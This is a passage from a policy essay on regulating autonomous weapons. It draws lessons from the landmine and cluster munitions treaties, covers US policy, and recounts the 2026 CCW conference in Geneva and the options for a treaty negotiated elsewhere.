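The landmine treaty followed a failed attempt at regulation. A 1980 protocol allowed armies to lay mines near towns only around military targets or in minefields with signs or fences. By the mid-1990s, Scharre and Lamberth report, there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries. The protocol's rules were not the only cause, because fighters laid many of the mines in civil wars, which it did not cover. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decides by consensus, and in 1995 only 14 of its governments supported a ban. Campaigners and sympathetic governments pursued a separate treaty outside the convention, and 122 states signed it in Ottawa in December 1997. It bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines. A similar process produced the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which 94 states signed in Oslo in 2008. Cluster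 munitions scatter small bombs, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians years later.

The United States, Russia and China joined neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty. By 2022, however, 164 states had joined the landmine treaty, and governments had removed or destroyed more than 53 million mines. No state that signed the cluster munitions treaty had used the weapons, but Russia, Syria and Saudi Arabia, which were all outside it, had used them.

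There is some evidence that stigma affected states outside the treaties, but the effect did not last. In 2014 the United States pledged not to use antipersonnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula. President Trump cancelled that policy in 2020. President Biden restored it in 2022 but approved sending antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in 2024.

Both treaties have simple prohibitions and complicated definitions. The cluster munitions treaty exempts weapons that contain fewer than ten submunitions and meet several other conditions, including that each submunition can "detect and engage a single target object". Australia insisted on wording that let it keep a shell of this kind. Negotiators exempted such weapons partly because they find their own targets, reasoning that this made them less dangerous to civilians.

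*The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* (*Yale Law Journal*, 2015) argues for regulation and draws its lesson from a 1996 revision of the landmine protocol rather than the Ottawa treaty. But many governments considered that revision inadequate, so they negotiated the Ottawa treaty a year later.

Five countries have since left the landmine treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on December 27, 2025, and Finland on January 10, 2026. Poland followed on February 20, as Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports. In March 2025 the defense ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states had said the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and their forces needed more freedom to choose weapons. Finland also cited the threat from Russia. In March 2025 Lithuania had already become the first country to leave the cluster munitions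 treaty, for similar reasons.

Ukraine says it has suspended the landmine treaty for the duration of the war. Global Rift reports that Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not permit this. Ukraine also could not have left during the war, because a withdrawal by a country at war does not take effect until the war ends.

Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes part of the toll to new use, production and acquisition of antipersonnel mines. MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) reports that clearance destroyed 115,000 antipersonnel mines in 2025.

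The withdrawals support part of the inevitability argument. Five democracies that gave up landmines when they felt safe wanted them back once they felt threatened, even though the stigma remained. Russia, the neighbor they feared, had never joined the landmine treaty, so their membership did nothing to restrain it. A ban on autonomous weapons without Russia would put the same countries in the same position. But most members have stayed in the landmine treaty, and the five that left gave legal notice rather than cheating. Russia does belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, and none of its neighbors has left that treaty.

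### Why some bans hold

Scharre and Lamberth explain the record by whether states want a ban and whether the ban is workable. Whether states want it depends on how useful the weapon is compared with how horrible it seems. Whether it is workable depends on how clear the line is between what is banned and what is allowed, whether armies can comply in practice, whether others can verify compliance, and how many states have to take part. Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, had listed only three factors in his 2018 book *Army of None*: horror, usefulness and the number of parties that must cooperate.

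They find that complete bans have generally lasted better than rules on use, which counts against Anderson and Waxman's preference for such rules. They also find that it makes little difference whether an agreement is legally binding. In wartime, they argue, armies hold back out of fear of retaliation rather than disapproval, which counts against Human Rights Watch's reliance on stigma.

The table rates the cases above on five of these factors. The ratings are rough judgments based largely on Scharre and Lamberth's histories, not scores they assign.

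| Weapon | Military value | Horror | Clarity of the line | Ability to verify | States needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines against merchant ships | High | High | Low | Medium | Few | Rules collapsed |
| Bombing of cities | Overestimated | High | Low | Medium | Few | Rules collapsed |
| Poison gas | Limited | Very high | High | High since 1997 | Many | Mostly held |
| Blinding lasers | Limited | High | High | Low | Many | Held |
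| Landmines | Medium | High | High | Medium | Many | Mostly held; five states left |
| Cluster munitions | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | Many | Held among members; one left |
| Autonomous weapons | Probably high | Disputed | Disputed | Very low | Many | No ban yet |

There are too few cases to show which factor matters most. Poison gas and blinding lasers had limited military value, and their bans drew a clear line, so either factor could explain why those bans held. The cases also influenced one another, since many of the same groups campaigned against landmines and then cluster munitions. Military value is easiest to judge in hindsight. The delegates of 1899 badly misjudged submarines, and people today could overestimate or underestimate the value of autonomous weapons. Judgments about whether a ban has worked can also become outdated. In 2022, Scharre and Lamberth described the landmine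 ban as largely successful, but less than four years later five countries had left it.

The table still gives reason for pessimism, because autonomous weapons have no clear advantage on any of the five factors. Verification looks worst, since a government could install prohibited software after inspectors leave. Inspections can also expose weaknesses that a rival could exploit. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a later version of the study, draws this point from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman.

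Scharre and Lamberth suggest basing restrictions on features that inspectors can see. Cold War treaties banned or limited whole classes of missile, whatever warhead they carried, because nobody could easily check the warheads. Governments worried about swarms of small autonomous drones could likewise ban all small armed drones. That would be much easier to verify than a ban on only the autonomous ones, but armies would also have to give up remotely piloted ones, which Human Rights Watch's proposed treaty would let them keep.

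## What armed forces and governments have done since 2012

Anderson and Waxman's argument was partly a forecast, so events since 2012 can test it. They expected automation to spread through armed forces in small steps, with speed and jamming leading to full autonomy in a few weapons. They also expected a treaty to gain little support from the states most likely to build such weapons.

### Weapons in use

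In 2012, armed forces already had supervised missile defenses, such as Phalanx, Patriot and Iron Dome, that count as autonomous weapons under the Defense Department's definition. Their continued use therefore doesn't confirm the prediction that autonomous weapons are inevitable. A better test is whether armed forces have since fielded weapons that choose their own targets without anyone able to intervene.

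Drones make this hard to judge because two very different kinds can look the same from outside. Suppose a pilot chooses a truck as the target on the video feed, and a jammer then cuts the radio link. One kind of drone keeps tracking the truck and steers into it. This drone is semi-autonomous because a person chose the target. Another kind searches the area after losing its link and attacks whatever its software classifies as an enemy vehicle. That drone selects its own target, which is what the ban campaign objects to.

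Jamming creates demand both for weapons that can finish an attack on a target the pilot has chosen and for weapons that choose their own targets. The first kind solves part of the problem while leaving the choice of target to a person, so Anderson and Waxman's example, in which engineers remove an armed robot's radio link, leaves out a point where development could stop. But the first kind doesn't help if the enemy jams the link before the pilot has found a target.

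Most documented use seems to be of weapons that are not fully autonomous. *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (The Straits Times, November 2026), a Reuters report, described the AI-assisted weapons already used in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East as "semi-autonomous". Claims of full autonomy come largely from campaigners citing the press. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute pointed Reuters to media reports of early use of fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) cites *New York Times* reporting on civilian deaths in Ukraine linked to autonomous weapons. Magnus Løvold writes for a newsletter from Lex International, which advocates a treaty.

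The Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) is more cautious. Activists say that armies have deployed drones able to strike independently "in some select instances", but not widely. Activists have a motive for saying both things, since early use makes a treaty urgent and limited use makes it seem achievable. Even so, their account is close to Anderson and Waxman's more careful prediction that genuine autonomy would appear but remain rare.

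That supports their judgment about the technology, but it is much weaker evidence about treaties, because no treaty on autonomous weapons existed in those years. The researchers who signed the 2015 open letter also expected an arms race if a major power pushed ahead without a ban. The two sides disagreed about what would happen if there were a ban.

### American policy

The United States has roughly followed Anderson and Waxman's recommendation by developing standards inside the Defense Department. Its directive on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could exercise that judgment when deciding to launch a weapon, without approving each target. Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder*, by a former member of the US delegation to the Geneva talks, says many governments think this standard requires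 too little human involvement with the weapon itself.

In June 2026 the president gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, with the stated purpose of "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. House and Senate drafts of the annual defense bill would require autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. A commander can be responsible for a weapon without controlling what it hits, so this requirement, too, is weaker than meaningful human control.

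Governments can adapt national policy quickly, which is part of its appeal to critics of a treaty. They can also undo it easily, as the United States did when it reversed its landmine policy more than once.

The Pentagon is building an organization around autonomous weapons. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, one of the senior headquarters that direct US forces. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will set up its own component. Two months after the announcement, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous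 Warfare Command*).

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, writes that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has exposed a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. The drafts in Congress call for a "Robotic and Autonomous Systems" command, but it could run thousands of remotely piloted drones without owning one that selects its own targets. Even so, a command brings budgets, contracts and careers with it. Anderson and Waxman warn against regulating only after governments have spent the money, and their warning applies to a treaty as much as to national reviews.

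### From a ban to a two-part treaty

Supporters of a treaty now ask for something different from the ban that Human Rights Watch proposed in 2012. The International Committee of the Red Cross states the new approach most clearly. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) says the aim "is not to ban all autonomous weapons". It proposes two sets of rules:

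- a prohibition on weapons that pose an unacceptable risk of breaking international humanitarian law, including unpredictable ones and ones that target people directly; and
- restrictions on all the others, covering the types of targets they may attack and the area, duration, situations and scale of their use.

The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, has moved the same way. Its *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) calls for a binding instrument that would regulate autonomous weapons, require meaningful human control and prohibit anti-personnel systems.

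Part of this change comes from different definitions. Human Rights Watch's proposed ban would have covered only fully autonomous weapons. The Red Cross defines autonomous weapons broadly, much as the Pentagon does, so it needs a category for systems that should stay legal. Phalanx would presumably be restricted rather than banned, because it fires at missiles.

The rest is a concession, because the attacks that Schmitt defended, on tanks in the desert and warships far out at sea, could stay lawful under the Red Cross proposal if the weapon were predictable enough. The proposal would still prohibit the small drone in *Bombs, Bots* because it targets people. The disagreement over which weapons to prohibit has therefore narrowed mainly to those that target people and those whose behavior nobody can predict. Anderson and Waxman had also moved closer in 2014, when they accepted an eventual instrument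 short of a ban.

The Red Cross even accepts a version of the inevitability claim, writing that it is "no longer a question of whether autonomous weapons will be used" and that governments should concentrate on how to regulate them. This statement is consistent with Anderson and Waxman's position in 2012, but the Red Cross takes it as a reason to negotiate binding rules at once, before the weapons are widespread.

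### The road to the 2026 conference

Governments have discussed these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties. In 2016 the parties agreed to set up a group of experts. Just Security reports that over the following decade the group adopted 11 guiding principles and six reports of conclusions, none of them legally binding. Its members agreed, for example, that states can limit the number of attacks a weapon makes without human involvement and design it to deactivate itself.

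This is the sort of informal norm that Anderson and Waxman favored. They were also right that defining autonomous weapons would be difficult. After ten years, the experts agreed that these weapons identify, select and engage targets, but had not settled on a definition. Governments still disagreed, for instance, about whether to include non-lethal systems.

States found it even harder to agree on human control. A majority wanted the text to require "meaningful human control", but the United States and others objected that the phrase means different things to different states. The working draft instead required "human judgment and control", with a note that this did not imply constant direct control.

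In 2023 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) asked its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to formulate elements of an instrument by consensus, without deciding whether it would be binding. By September 2026 more than 70 states regarded the draft as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots says these states include some with a declared military interest in autonomous weapons, so some supporters would have something to give up under a treaty.

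That month all 128 parties accepted a non-binding text. The News International's *128 countries agree on framework for global rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) called it a breakthrough, but Løvold reports that the United States and Russia had deleted or weakened widely supported provisions.

Two proposals for the next step followed in October. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due the same year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 30 days spread over 2027 and 2028.

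On October 29 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution urging the CCW to "advance to negotiations" (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. The resolution called for an "instrument", which need not be legally binding, so governments that wanted talks but no binding law could support it.

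### Geneva, November 16–21, 2026

The conference nearly failed before delegates discussed weapons. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day because it wanted to restrict when observers could speak. It was targeting the European Union, which had used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. Delegates kept talking informally to get around the objection.

By the middle of the week, a majority supported a binding protocol. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The other governments took a range of positions. The table draws on Reuters, Løvold, and reports by Politico and NPR that Stanciuc (2026) summarizes in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

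| Government | Position around the conference |
|---|---|
| Russia | Rejected "negotiate" and any mention of prohibitions and restrictions |
| United States | Five more years of talks, leading to voluntary guidelines |
| Israel | Existing humanitarian law is sufficient |
| Britain | Negotiate, but leave open whether the result binds; resisted binding rules, according to EU diplomats |
| Japan, South Korea, Turkey | Resisted binding rules, according to the same diplomats |
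| France | A document with binding and non-binding parts |
| Germany | An "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol |
| The seven sponsors | A binding protocol, negotiated within a year |

China's position is harder to classify. Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* argues that China's test for an unacceptable weapon is so narrow that systems with substantial autonomy could still pass it. China could therefore accept a prohibition based on that test and give up very little. Neither China nor Ukraine was among the five states that voted against the October resolution, although Ukraine is fighting a war in which jamming and drones matter a great deal.

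*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) describes how the text changed over the last two days. On Thursday evening the key words of Schialer's proposal were all in square brackets, meaning delegates had not agreed on them. On Friday a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law, with further rules "where appropriate". The majority then gave up the protocol, first for an instrument that they would presume to be a protocol, and then for one with "binding and non-binding elements".

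At about two on Saturday morning, the text proposed only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly still objected. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that supporters of a treaty had softened their position because they feared leaving with nothing.

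The final decision gives the parties until 2028 to develop an instrument, which may or may not be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty. Julien Thöni, the Swiss president of the conference, told AFP that the coming talks should determine which weapons the law can forbid and which it can regulate (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

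### Failed forecast or blocked vote

Much of this is broadly consistent with what Anderson and Waxman expected. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, and several other countries with advanced armed forces were reluctant. The vote in New York drew wide support but committed nobody to a treaty, and that support led to very little in Geneva. Even if every other government had agreed on a protocol, it would not have bound the countries that refused to join.

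The CCW decides by consensus, so one state can block any decision, and Russia has used this power on matters that have nothing to do with autonomy. In the week before the conference, two annual meetings on mines, booby traps and explosive remnants of war ended without adopting an agenda because of the same dispute over observers' speaking rights. The CCW's record is therefore weak evidence of whether a treaty on autonomous weapons is possible. Procedure was not the only obstacle, though. The United States objected to Russia's conditions for observers but also opposed a binding treaty on its merits.

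The case against a ban also does not fully explain the retreat. Friday's draft failed too, although it would mostly have codified existing humanitarian law, which is close to the minimum that Anderson, Reisner and Waxman had thought an instrument should do. Their warning that early negotiations would harden positions may apply, but these governments had been talking for more than a decade, and Russia's delegation reportedly had no instructions to accept any negotiations.

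Russia and the United States fought hard against a protocol, which suggests that they expected it to harm them, perhaps by damaging their reputations or bringing pressure from allies. If they had thought it would be ineffective, they could have let others write one and stayed out, as they did with landmines. But objecting to a word takes little effort under a consensus rule, and a government may also oppose a treaty because it expects to comply while its rivals cheat, which is close to Anderson and Waxman's own worry.

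### Negotiating elsewhere

Supporters have three ways around the veto, one of which stays inside the CCW. Under Article 8, a majority of the parties can require a conference to negotiate a new protocol. Stop Killer Robots puts the threshold at 65, and by its count in August, 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate from the experts' text. That margin is thin, because a state that is ready to negotiate by consensus might still hesitate to force a conference on the United States and Russia.

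The General Assembly is another possibility, since it can act by majority. It has passed yearly resolutions on autonomous weapons since 2023 and has held a separate meeting on the weapons, which KSL's *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags* describes as its first. That meeting also covered subjects the CCW leaves out, such as human rights and use by armed groups. Just Security notes that the Assembly has so far used its resolutions to encourage the Geneva talks, not to replace them.

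A group of willing states could also write a treaty on its own, as others did with landmines and cluster munitions. Before the conference, Grete Herlofson, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare such a "parallel process" (Løvold, 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*). The chair of the expert talks had warned that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty, as Le Poidevin reported for Reuters.

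A treaty of this kind could be in place within a few years and have clearer rules than any that Russia or the United States would accept. Its members would have to decide what to do about allies that stayed out. Just Security warns that a split could make it harder for NATO forces to operate together. Belgium, one of the seven sponsors, is a NATO member, and its troops might not be allowed to use weapons that American troops beside them could use.
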